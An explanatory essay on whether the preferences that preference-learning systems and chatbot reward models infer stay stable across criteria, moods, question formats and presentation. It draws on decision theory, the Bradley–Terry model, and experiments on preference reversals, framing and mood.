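# Whether Learned Preferences Stay the Same Across Criteria, Moods and Ways of Asking

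## What would it mean for a learned preference to stay the same across contexts?

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their choices, ratings or rankings. Companies that build chatbots rely on it. People compare two replies to the same prompt, a network called the reward model learns to give the preferred reply a higher score, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to produce replies that score well. Roboticists use the same idea to teach a robot how its owner likes a job done. But a person's answer to the same comparison can depend on how tired they are, what they think the question is about, when they are asked and how the question is worded. A preference is invariant under such a change if it stays the same when the change occurs.

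### Preferences, utilities and choices

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks one thing above another whether or not it is better in itself. A preference ordering ranks the options from most to least preferred. Theorists usually want this ordering to be complete, meaning that for any two options the person either prefers one or is indifferent, and transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Philosophers dispute whether rationality requires either condition. If both hold and the number of options is finite, a utility function can represent the ordering by giving each option a number, higher for options the person prefers more.

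If only the order matters, the numbers 3, 2, 1 represent a ranking as well as 100, 2, 1 do. Giving the distances meaning takes more evidence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows the classic way to get it. If someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam for a holiday, we can offer them either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until they have no preference. If that happens at a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff, so the utilities of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff are 0, 3/4 and 1. Multiplying these by four and adding one gives 1, 4 and 5, which work just as well. Utility functions that differ only by a positive rescaling and a shift count as the same, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do for temperature.

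Elicitation is any procedure for getting a person to express a preference, and lotteries are a laborious one. Most learners work from plain pairwise choices, with the help of a statistical model of how utilities give rise to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount. It gives the chance of choosing option a over option b as

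P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(a) − u(b))))

Two options with equal utilities each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher option's chance to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 4 to 98%. Fitting the model means finding the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose that on 100 evenings a person chooses between phoning a friend and going for a run, and phones 73 times. Utilities of 6 for the call and 5 for the run fit almost exactly, because the natural logarithm of 73/27 is nearly 1. Utilities of 106 and 105 fit equally well, because only the difference enters the formula.

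Rescaling matters a little more here than in the holiday example. Doubling the utilities to 12 and 10 raises the model's prediction from 73 calls in 100 to 88. The Bradley–Terry model ties the unit of utility to the amount of randomness in a person's choices, so people who choose more consistently get more widely spaced utilities. But a change in how reliably someone chooses isn't by itself a change in what they want, so a rescaled function still counts as the same preference.

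The model is also quite rigid. If calls beat runs 73% of the time and runs beat films 73% of the time, then under the model calls must beat films 88% of the time. It also can't represent someone who usually picks calls over runs, runs over films, and films over calls. Fitting it to choices that break the pattern still returns a set of utilities. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that these utilities belong to the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real choice frequencies, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The utilities therefore depend partly on which comparisons someone collected.

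### Context, and one person's free evening

Context is whatever can vary while the options stay the same: the criterion, the person's mood or bodily state, the time, and the format and wording of the question. The criterion is the aim or standard by which the person compares the options. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they mean to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Utility can be written as a function of both the option and the context, u(option, context). *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses this form to study hidden context, which affects the answers but is missing from the learner's data. When context is hidden, a standard learner ranks the options by their average rate of winning, or Borda count.

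Take one person with a free evening who could call a friend (C), go for a run (R) or watch a film (F).

| Context | Utilities | Ordering | Rescaled, worst = 0 and best = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested; "what would you enjoy?" | C 6, R 5, F 4 | C, R, F | C 1, R 0.5, F 0 |
| Tired; "what would you enjoy?" | C 5, F 4, R 1 | C, F, R | C 1, F 0.75, R 0 |
| "What will you be glad of tomorrow?" | R 12, C 5, F 2 | R, C, F | R 1, C 0.3, F 0 |

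The three orderings all differ, and the last column shows that no rescaling or shift turns one row into another. Choices within one context fix only the differences within it, so a learner could add 100 to every number in a row without changing any prediction. The 12 is therefore not a sign that the person cares more about tomorrow than about tonight. Comparing numbers between rows takes evidence that links the rows. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strong preferences are, makes the more general claim that comparisons are meaningful only between items connected by similar training comparisons.

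The person puts the call above the film in every row of the table. Salant and Rubinstein (2008) formalize this kind of consistency in *(A, f)*. They pair each set of options A with a frame f, which is observable information that affects the choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options, such as the order of names on a ballot. They then define a relation that ranks x over y only if the person chooses x over y under every frame. If the three rows were frames, this relation would rank the call over the film but leave the run unranked against both. Someone who watched this person's evenings without knowing the contexts would see calls and runs, but never a film as long as all three options were available.

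The rows may not really be frames. Salant and Rubinstein warn that some accompanying information is relevant, as when a matchmaker's best choice of man depends on the woman he is to meet. Tiredness seems more like the woman in this example than like the ballot. Running on tired legs is a different experience from running on fresh ones, and one could fairly call it a different option. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Broome treats apparent inconsistencies in general this way. If the setting changes how a person perceives an option, he thinks the option's description should include the setting. The problem is that this approach can explain away any inconsistency. If the descriptions include enough context, no option ever comes up twice, and preferences are invariant only because there are no repeated choices to compare.

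A changed answer is not obviously a fault, even when only the wording differs. The principle of description invariance rules out such changes, so a treatment described as having an 85% survival rate should get the same verdict when described as having a 15% death rate. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) reply in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that the principle depends on two assumptions: that rational preferences are complete, and that the choice of words conveys nothing relevant. Someone who has never decided how calls compare with runs may pick the call after one wording and the run after another without making an error either time.

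### Same answer, same ordering, same representation

"The preference stayed the same" can mean that a single answer, the whole ordering, or the representation stayed the same. The representation is what the learner stores, namely a utility function and the features that make it up. Nearly any combination of these three can change while the rest stay the same.

In the table, the person always picks the call over the film, even though the ordering of the options changes. Answers can also change by chance while the ordering stays the same. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, someone whose utilities stay at 6 for the call and 5 for the run will choose the run 27% of the time. If they are asked on two separate evenings, their answers will differ about 39% of the time.

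An ordering can also stay the same while the utilities behind it change. In another context, the call might be worth 6, the run 5 and the film 1, which gives the same ordering as the rested row. A coin flip between the call and the film is worth 5 on average in the rested row, the same as the run. In the new context it is worth only 3.5, so the run is better. A learner that kept only the ordering would miss this difference, which matters when outcomes are uncertain.

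In the most interesting case, the representation of a preference stays fixed while the orderings it produces change. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) describes a kitchen robot that may pass over the stove when the stove is cold but must keep its distance when it is hot. In the paper's account, the owner's preference for safety over efficiency stays the same in both situations, and the heat changes only how much distance from the stove matters to safety. The robot therefore learns separately how context changes each feature and how the owner trades the features off.

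The free evening can have the same structure. Give each activity an enjoyment when fresh (C 6, R 5, F 4) and an effort (C 1, R 4, F 0), let t stand for tiredness on a scale from 0 to 1, and set

u = enjoyment − t × effort

With t at 0 this reproduces the rested row, and with t at 1 the tired row. The stored numbers never change. A lookup table with a separate entry for each context would reproduce both rows too, and in an empty sense it is also a single representation, so matching the known rows cannot be the test. What the effort rule adds is a prediction: the run should fall below the film once t passes one quarter, and one could check that on a mildly tiring day. (Psychologists impose a related condition on questionnaires, measurement invariance, which requires a question to measure the same thing on the same scale in every group or on every occasion.)

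The rule fails on the question about tomorrow because no value of t between 0 and 1 puts the run first. The learner would need at least one more feature, perhaps lasting benefit, and some way for the question to change how much each feature counts. Many philosophers take a person's overall preference to be, in some sense, the sum of partial preferences about particular aspects. Others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, hold that people construct the overall preference at the moment it is elicited, under the influence of the setting. If that is right, the partial preferences might be stable even though there is no existing overall ordering for a learner to recover.

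Finally, two learners can give the same answers but represent the person's preferences differently. If we train one learner with the effort term and another without it, using only data from rested evenings, they will agree on every comparison in the data. But when the person comes home exhausted, one will rank the film above the run and the other will do the reverse. No amount of extra data from rested evenings could have shown which was right.

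### Acting where nobody has asked

Learners often have to apply preferences outside the conditions in which they learned them, and chatbot training itself creates this problem. People judge replies from one version of the system, and optimisation then produces a system with different replies, which the reward model must score without having seen similar ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, calls the resulting loss of accuracy the reward-model generalization gap. People's preferences also change. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) lists cultural context, task requirements, expertise and long interaction with the system among the causes, and notes that a fixed reward model can adapt only through retraining on new data.

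*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of what a model learns from one preference dataset carries over to another. The researchers trained a small reward model on a dataset's own labels, then used it to label further pairs for training a larger model. They tested both models on that dataset and on others in the same broad category, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, that had different prompts, styles of reply and instructions to the raters. After training on one harmlessness dataset, a larger model beat its small teacher by 1.48 percentage points on that dataset's test questions but by only 0.52 on another's. In a helpfulness experiment, even with a technique the researchers had designed to improve transfer, the larger model beat its teacher by 0.33 points on the training dataset's test questions and fell 2.61 points below it on one of the other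 datasets. These differences are modest, and because so much changed at once, they cannot show whether the criterion, the raters or the replies were responsible. They do show that success on familiar comparisons does not reliably predict success on unfamiliar ones.

Suppose an assistant has learned what the person with the free evening prefers when rested, but tonight the person is tired and the friend is out. The person prefers the run when rested, the film by 3 when tired, and the run by 10 when asked about tomorrow. "C over F", the only preference that held in every context, doesn't help because the friend can't be called. If the assistant kept only this invariant preference, it would have nothing to suggest, and if it kept everything, it would have two contradictory suggestions. Even "C over F" might be reversed by something like a sore throat, since it has been tested in only three contexts.

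*What is ambitious value learning?*, a post in an online series on AI alignment, describes the most demanding version of the project, which is to infer from behaviour a utility function that captures what humans care about, so that an AI maximising it could do better for people than they do for themselves. A commenter objected that someone with different life experiences would end up with different values, so watching a person in many simulated lives could not yield one complete and consistent function. The author conceded that, if so, any scheme that seeks the true human utility function is in trouble. The commenter then suggested first learning how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, and learning the rest only from lives that go that way. The author replied that this still assumes people may be mistaken in everything else they do but not in what they say about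 how they want their lives to go.

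## Why do the criterion and the form of the question change the ordering?

### Criteria as weights

We can now add lasting benefit to the example of the free evening. Suppose the person is rested, so that effort drops out of the sum, and scores the activities like this:

| Activity | Enjoyment | Lasting benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Call | 6 | 5 |
| Run | 5 | 12 |
| Film | 4 | 2 |

We can treat a criterion as a set of weights on the attributes. If lasting benefit has a weight w between 0 and 1 and enjoyment has the rest, then

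u = (1 − w) × enjoyment + w × lasting benefit

The question "what would you enjoy?" puts w at 0, and the ordering is call, run, film. "What will you be glad of tomorrow?" puts w at 1, and the ordering is run, call, film. The switch comes at w = 1/8, where the call and the run are both worth 5.875. None of the six scores changes along the way. (The figure of 1/8 means nothing by itself. If we measured lasting benefit in units twice as large, the switch would come at about 0.22.)

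The film ranks below the call at every value of w because the call is better on both attributes, so in decision-theory terms the call dominates the film. A preference for a dominating option holds when a new criterion changes only the weights on these attributes, but it is also the kind of preference a learner could most easily have guessed.

The weighted sum is a convenient assumption, and people may not compare options by adding. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) describes methods that instead count the criteria on which one option is at least as good as another. Suppose three options score (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2) on three criteria, and an option wins if it is at least as good as its rival on two of them. Then the first option beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Fixed scores and a fixed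 rule thus produce a cycle, which the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent. Some of these methods add a veto, so that an option cannot win if it is worse by two points or more on any criterion. Here the veto blocks all three wins and leaves the options unranked.

Raters of chatbot replies usually have to decide for themselves how much weight to give each quality. Suppose a user complains that a landlord won't return a deposit, and one reply explains the law, another offers sympathy and a third drafts a letter to the landlord. A rater will prefer the explanation if they take "helpful" to mean informative, the sympathy if they take it to mean supportive, and the letter if they take it to mean actionable. Longer instructions don't necessarily settle the weights. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, told raters to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well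 as their own subjective judgment, but not how to trade these off. Datasets that pool judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness mix the weights further.

Li, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *PrefPalette*, estimated weights of this kind from votes on comments in 45 Reddit forums. They had a large language model rewrite comments to show more or less of one attribute, such as politeness or humour, and used the results to train small models to recognise 19 attributes. They then trained another model to predict which of two comments had received more net upvotes, and recorded how much weight it placed on each attribute in each forum. Verbosity carried more weight in scholarly forums, sarcasm and directness in forums about conflict, and empathy in support groups. The forums differ in their members and subjects as well as their standards, so the comparison can't show that the same person would weigh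 attributes differently in different forums.

### Prices against choices

The form of a question can reverse a ranking even when the criterion seems fixed. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971), the classic demonstration, used pairs of bets with equal or nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average payoff of $3.95. The long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average payoff of $3.94.

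In the first experiment, 173 students saw pairs of bets, each with a safer bet and a long shot, and chose which they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. If both answers came from the same utilities, people would put the higher price on the bet they had chosen. The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they priced the long shot higher. When they chose the long shot, they priced the safer bet higher only 6% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

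Carelessness would produce reversals in both directions, so it is a poor explanation for such a lopsided result. Indifference doesn't explain it either. The students rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). When they chose the safer bet, their ratings averaged 3.10 if their prices later contradicted the choice and 3.06 if their prices agreed with it.

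The bets in that experiment were imaginary, so Lichtenstein and Slovic ran a smaller one in which 14 students played for money. Each student chose between the bets in every pair three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last choice. When a student named a selling price for a bet, the experimenter drew a random counteroffer and bought the bet if the offer was at least as high. Under this rule, students did best to name exactly what the bet was worth to them, because a higher price could lose them a sale they wanted and a lower one could commit them to a sale they would regret. Reversals became less common, but students still reversed more often after choosing the safer bet (56% of those choices) than after choosing the long shot (11%).

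The two psychologists later found the same behaviour among casino patrons, including for bets that lose money on average (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*). In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, the economists Grether and Plott (1979) tested explanations that would have left standard economic theory intact, such as weak incentives, but the reversals persisted. Cailloux and Destercke report that researchers now agree that preference reversals exist but still debate how best to explain and predict them.

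Prices also depend on how the question is asked. In another of the 1971 experiments, 66 students gave the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept for it. Selling prices for the long shots had averaged $3.56 more than the bets' average payoff, while buying prices were close to it. The students reversed after 51% of their choices of the safer bet and 27% of their choices of the long shot, a much weaker asymmetry than with selling prices. This experiment used 49 pairs, enough to show which features of the bets affected choices and which affected prices. The difference in possible losses correlated at 0.82 with how many students chose the safer bet, but had no differential effect on their prices. The ratio of possible winnings correlated at 0.55 with how many priced the long shot higher, and at −0.03 with how many chose the safer bet. In the weighted sum, the weight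 was therefore on losses when students chose and on winnings when they set prices.

### Why prices and choices disagree

One explanation is scale compatibility, the idea that an attribute gets more weight when the answer is in the same units. Prices are in dollars, so the amount a bet could win matters more when people price it than when they choose between bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that this happens because people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downward for the odds and the possible loss, usually not by enough. A choice between two bets doesn't give them such a starting point.

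Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, tested this against the possibility that people's choices are intransitive. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $6. We can offer them $5 for certain against each bet. If they take the $5 over the long shot, their $6 price was too high relative to their own choices. If they take the long shot over the $5, and the $5 over the safer bet, their choices form a cycle and mispricing is not the cause. Cycles accounted for only about a tenth of the reversals, and overpricing of the long shot alone for nearly two thirds. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a failure of procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking should reveal the same ordering. They found a similar reversal with delayed payments, where the size of the payment again had more influence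 on prices than on choices.

The test locates the mismatch between prices and choices but can't show which is right. "Overpriced" here means overpriced relative to choices. Someone who trusted the prices could equally say that people choose the long shot too rarely.

Another explanation, the prominence hypothesis, holds that people give more weight to the attribute they consider most important when they choose than when they have to work out an exact trade-off. Cailloux and Destercke describe a 1988 experiment about two programmes for a polluted beach. One would clean the whole beach for $750,000 a year and the other would clean part of it for $250,000. Of 104 people who chose directly, 48% picked the complete clean-up. Another 170 people did a matching task, in which they filled in a missing number to make the two options equally good. If someone answered, for instance, that the partial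 clean-up would be as good as the complete one at $400,000, we can infer that they prefer it at its actual cost of $250,000. By this kind of inference, only 12% preferred the complete clean-up.

Prominence and compatibility often lead to the same prediction. If people fill in a missing cost, both imply that cost will count for more than it does in a choice. To separate the two, an experimenter can ask people to fill in the amount of pollution instead. Compatibility then implies that pollution will count for more than it does in a choice, while prominence implies that it will count for less. Both can operate at once, and may well do so in the bets, since people could overweight winnings when they set prices and the odds when they choose.

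Cailloux and Destercke conclude, more radically, that if someone chooses the safer bet but prices the long shot higher, a model of that person should leave the pair unranked. Their definition of preference, like Salant and Rubinstein's relation, requires a preference to hold under irrelevant changes of context. The alternative, which they say is common in experimental psychology, is to study only the preferences revealed by choices. That restores a complete ordering, but it poorly suits a learner that must combine several kinds of answer.

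### Wording and the other options on show

Framing effects occur when only the description changes, unlike in the earlier examples, where the task itself changed, such as from choosing to naming a price. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, 72% chose the certain one. A second group read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first programme 400 people would die for certain, and under the other there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

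In this experiment, however, "200 people will be saved" leaves the 400 deaths unstated, while the description of the risky programme covers both of its outcomes. Some people might therefore take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, which repeated and extended a 2024 study by DeKay and Dou, found that framing still matters when both options are described fully and in parallel. But the size and even the direction of the effect depend on how complete and how well matched the descriptions are, so a learner couldn't correct for framing by subtracting a fixed amount from every option described as a gain.

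Answers also depend on whether people see options together or one at a time. In *Less Is Better* (1998), Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for ice cream. Among people who saw only one serving, those shown 7 ounces overflowing a small cup offered more than those shown 8 ounces in a large cup that was not full. People who saw both servings offered more for the 8 ounces. An amount in ounces is hard to judge without a comparison, but it is easy to see whether a cup is full. Vonasch and colleagues repeated Hsee's experiments in 2023 and mostly found the same pattern.

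Adding an option that nobody wants can also change how people choose between the others. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which 70% of people prefer a trip to Paris and 30% a trip to London, both with free coffee. When a London trip without the coffee is added, which is strictly worse than the one with it, the share choosing London with coffee rises to 40%.

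The Bradley–Terry model cannot represent this effect. When the model is extended to more than two options, each option's chance of being chosen is proportional to e^u, so a new option can reduce the shares of people choosing Paris and London but cannot change the ratio between them. If nobody picks the trip without coffee, the ratio of Paris to London has fallen from 70:30 to 60:40. Fitting the model separately to the two sets of choices would show London gaining about 0.44 units of utility relative to Paris, though neither trip had changed.

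De Peuter and colleagues argue that such shifts can come from people with stable utilities who are unsure how good each option is, though some researchers have taken the shifts as evidence that people have no stable preferences. For someone who is unsure in this way, seeing that London with coffee beats another option is some evidence in its favour. A model built on this idea predicted people's choices modestly better than the Bradley–Terry model on four datasets, including one in which people compared three hotels by price and review score. It reduced the usual measure of prediction error by between 1% and 6%.

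The effect of dominated options also seems fragile. Frederick, Lee and Baskin, in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), found the effect when every attribute was a number in a table, but typically not when people tasted the product or saw a photograph of it. Reading two chatbot replies is arguably more like tasting two drinks than comparing two rows of figures, so dominated options may have less effect in chatbot training than in laboratory studies of consumer choice.

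### Ratings and rankings of AI replies

People paid to judge chatbot replies are often asked either to rate single replies or to choose between two. Bansal and colleagues compared these methods on 500 pairs of replies from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Some workers rated each reply on its own from 1 to 7, while others saw both replies and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers combined three workers' answers for each item. The verdict implied by the ratings differed from that of the direct comparison for 59.4% of the pairs.

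| Verdicts from ratings and from comparisons | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both favour the same reply | 27.3% |
| Both are ties | 13.3% |
| One is a tie and the other favours a reply | 45.0% |
| They favour opposite replies | 14.2% |

Most of the disagreement therefore involves ties, which are easy to produce on a seven-point scale. Outright reversals made up 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs in which both methods picked a winner. They tended to occur when the replies were close in quality.

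The study also used 13 workers for the ratings and a different 13 for the comparisons, so some of the disagreement must come from differences between people rather than methods. Even among workers doing the same comparisons, one worker's verdict matched the majority of three others only 62.7% of the time, with half credit when just one side called a tie. The language model GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks, and its ratings and comparisons disagreed on 58% of about 42,000 pairs. Only 8.9% were outright reversals. Reply order, another effect of form, produced many of its ties, because the researchers recorded a tie whenever swapping the replies changed the model's choice.

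Another experiment kept the seven-point scale and changed only whether raters saw the replies separately or side by side. The two sets of ratings implied different verdicts for 58% of 500 pairs, almost the same figure as before. This suggests that seeing the other reply matters at least as much as switching from ratings to choices, as it did with the ice cream.

Whether training on comparisons looked better than training on ratings also depended on how people evaluated the replies. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to select the best of 64 replies to new prompts. People then judged the selected replies against those of a stronger model. When they compared replies directly, selection by the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and selection by the rating-trained model raised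 it by 5.3. When they rated replies, the gains were nearly equal, at 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively.

### The same replies, read and heard

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) compared how people judge written and spoken chatbot replies. The study used 100 prompts, each with two replies, from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations. One group read the replies and another heard them converted to speech. Both groups read the earlier conversation as text and received the two replies one after the other. They scored each reply from 1 to 100 on a slider that showed no numbers, then picked a winner or declared a tie. The results come from 94 people, with about nine scores for each reply in each group.

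By average score, readers and listeners favoured the same reply for 53 of the 100 prompts, about what coin flips would produce. The disagreement on the other 47 is not enough to show that listening reversed the preference, because averages of nine scores are noisy and many pairs were close. Agreement rose when the researchers counted only pairs with a clearer winner. The scores' reliability was 0.81 for listeners and 0.74 for readers, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but these figures describe agreement about all 200 replies together. People can agree that the replies to one prompt are better than the replies to another and still disagree about which of two replies to the same prompt is better. A fairer benchmark for the 53 would be how often two separate groups of readers pick the same winner.

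The study's statistical model of individual judgments provides better evidence for a real effect. The model fitted significantly better when the researchers allowed the effect of listening to vary from prompt to prompt. The effect on the gap between the two scores typically varied by about 13 points, so listening helped one reply on some prompts and its rival on others. The effect was also related to context, as the two groups had different winners on 68% of the prompts that made sense only in light of the previous turn, compared with 35% of the self-contained ones. But different people did the reading and the listening, just as different people did the rating and the comparing in the earlier study, so the gambling experiments remain the better evidence that one person's ordering can reverse.

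Listeners also picked a winner when their two scores were closer, at 27.9 points apart on average, compared with 41.7 for readers. If listening only compressed the scale, every ordering would stay the same, as with the rescaled utilities for the free evening. A learner could still go wrong by treating every gap below some fixed size as a tie, because a cut-off chosen for readers would discard many of the listeners' preferences. In a follow-up on 30 prompts, a more expressive voice closed about 61% of the difference between listeners and readers, once the researchers had adjusted for how widely each person spread their scores.

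Both groups gave longer replies higher scores, but the effect was about 40% larger among readers, who can see at a glance how long a reply is. When people explained their choices, listeners used "user" and "help" more often, and readers used "detail" and "response" more often. Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listeners may judge whether a reply serves the person who asked, while readers look more closely at its content. If they are right, the change from text to speech also changed the criterion, even though both groups answered the same question.

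## How much do mood and other passing states change what people prefer?

Passing states can affect a choice in three ways. People may treat how they feel as information about what they are judging, so a good mood makes a mediocre film seem better. A state can also change what they want, as hunger, pain and sexual arousal do. And it can change how carefully they compare the options.

If a mood raises the utility of everything equally, it doesn't change the ordering, because only differences in utility affect choices. The person with the free evening prefers the call to the run by 1 when rested, so good news would put the run first only if it raised the run's utility by over 1 more than the call's. Tiredness could reorder the activities because it lowered the run's utility the most.

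Even if a good mood raises every rating by the same amount, it can mislead a system that learns from ratings. If someone rates one chatbot reply on a good day and a slightly better one on a bad day, the worse reply may get the higher score. When the person compares the two directly, a mood that makes both seem better by the same amount doesn't change which one they prefer.

Carelessness mostly adds noise. If fatigue halves the effect of every difference in utility, the person will choose the call over the run 62% of the time instead of 73%, but they will still choose the call more often unless they stop paying attention altogether. The ordering could change if tired people take shortcuts. A rater who stops checking facts and goes by length is weighting the attributes differently, as they would under a new criterion. Mood may matter here too, since *The effect of mood on risk taking* (Saka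 and Yildirim, 2024) mentions research that concluded that people in good moods process information better.

### Sunny days and life satisfaction

The best-known evidence that people treat mood as information comes from a 1983 study by the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore. A research assistant phoned students at the University of Illinois on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. According to Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2015), only 84 students took part, and those called on sunny days without any mention of the weather averaged 6.57 on a scale from 1 to 10. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, puts the difference between sunny and rainy days at 1.7 points. The difference disappeared when the assistant drew attention to the weather, presumably because the students then blamed their gloom on the rain rather than on their lives.

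That is an enormous effect. Simonsohn points out that people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse differ by only about 1.5 points. Larger surveys have found nothing like it. Feddersen and colleagues matched weather records to about 90,000 answers from an Australian household survey, and Simonsohn describes the effect there as basically zero. A study of a million Americans found no effect either, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. (*The temperature effect on perceived income*, a later paper on weather and survey answers, counts the Australian study among those that did find an effect. Both readings may be fair, because a survey that large can detect an effect too small to matter.)

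These surveys don't settle whether mood affects judgment, because weather barely affects mood. Yarkoni (2015), in *The mysterious inefficacy of weather*, cites a study of 1,233 Germans that found only very small links between weather and bad moods, and no link between weather and good moods. Simonsohn accepts that the theory may be right even if the weather result is wrong.

Even if mood does affect life satisfaction, that is only one rating, and mood can reorder preferences only by changing at least two ratings by different amounts. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review of how moods combine with feelings about the thing a person is judging, describes an experiment that found such an unequal effect. Participants sat in a pleasant or an unpleasant room, then rated their lives and their housing. Those in the pleasant room were more satisfied with their lives but less satisfied with their housing,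 perhaps because their own rooms looked worse by comparison.

### Desserts shown one at a time

Qiu and Yeung (2008), in *Mood and Comparative Judgment*, suspected that mood can affect a choice because it doesn't affect every option alike. In their account, people attribute their mood to the first option they evaluate and, having explained the feeling, disregard it when they evaluate the rest.

Researchers had 131 students in Singapore spend about 20 minutes writing about an event that made them happy or unhappy. The students then looked at photographs of three mango desserts, one after another, and chose one. Of the happy students, 49.2% chose the dessert they had seen first, compared with 25.8% of the unhappy students. Happy students also rated that dessert higher, while the two groups' ratings of the other desserts did not differ significantly. The researchers varied the order of the desserts,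 so the effect came from position rather than from a particular dessert.

In a second experiment, the desserts had different flavours, and the students knew they would learn each flavour only when they saw the photograph. Qiu and Yeung expected them to see all the desserts before judging any, and then to start with the one freshest in their minds. This time 48% of the happy students and 26% of the unhappy ones chose the last dessert. In a later experiment, the researchers told some students to judge at once and others to wait. The pattern was broadly the same, although the effect of waiting narrowly missed statistical significance.

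In a version with two desserts and 55 students, 69.0% of the happy students and 38.5% of the unhappy ones chose the first dessert. In the Bradley–Terry model, that is a difference of about 1.27 units in the first dessert's favour, more than the gap between the call and the run. But the desserts were about equally attractive to begin with. An option with a lead of 3 units would win 95% of the time, and still 85% of the time after losing 1.27 units. If a learner's data include each pair in both orders equally often, an effect like this will pull the choice frequencies towards 50% without reversing them.

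None of these students were judging chatbot replies. Qiu and Yeung note that feelings have little influence on judgments of things that don't normally arouse feelings. Mood might therefore matter less when someone compares two answers about tax law than when they compare two jokes.

### Disgust, sadness and prices

Lerner, Small and Loewenstein, in *Heart Strings and Purse Strings* (2004), found that sadness and disgust could have opposite effects on how much people valued an object. If people simply read a bad feeling as a bad sign, both emotions should have lowered the value. The researchers showed 199 people, mostly students, a four-minute film clip of the death of a boy's mentor, a man using a filthy toilet, or fish on a coral reef. In what looked like a separate study, the participants then made 28 choices between a set of highlighter pens and amounts of cash from $0.50 to $14. Half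 of them already owned the pens and could sell them, and the other half could take either the pens or the cash. The researchers paid out on one choice at random.

After watching the fish, owners wanted $4.80 on average to part with the pens, while non-owners valued them at $3.70. People usually ask more for something they own, which is called the endowment effect. Disgust lowered both prices and removed the gap between them. Sadness lowered the owners' price but raised the non-owners', so that non-owners valued the pens more than owners did. Lerner and colleagues' explanation is that disgusted people want to get rid of things and avoid taking in new ones, whereas sad people want to change their circumstances, which they can do by either buying or selling.

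Each price summarises a series of choices between pens and money, so a change in price means that some of those choices reversed. Garg, Williams and Lerner (2018), in *The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited*, repeated the part of the experiment that tested sad non-owners, using 111 students, different films and a water bottle. Sad students valued the bottle at $6.42 on average, and neutral students at $5.35. Given a choice between the bottle and $6, the average sad student would take the bottle and the average neutral student would take the cash. The difference was 0.40 standard deviations, so if the prices in both groups followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen sad student would name a higher price than a randomly chosen neutral one about 61% of the time.

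Combining the two studies gives an estimate of 0.43 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.12 to 0.77. Lerner worked on both studies, so a large replication by other researchers would be more informative than the combined estimate.

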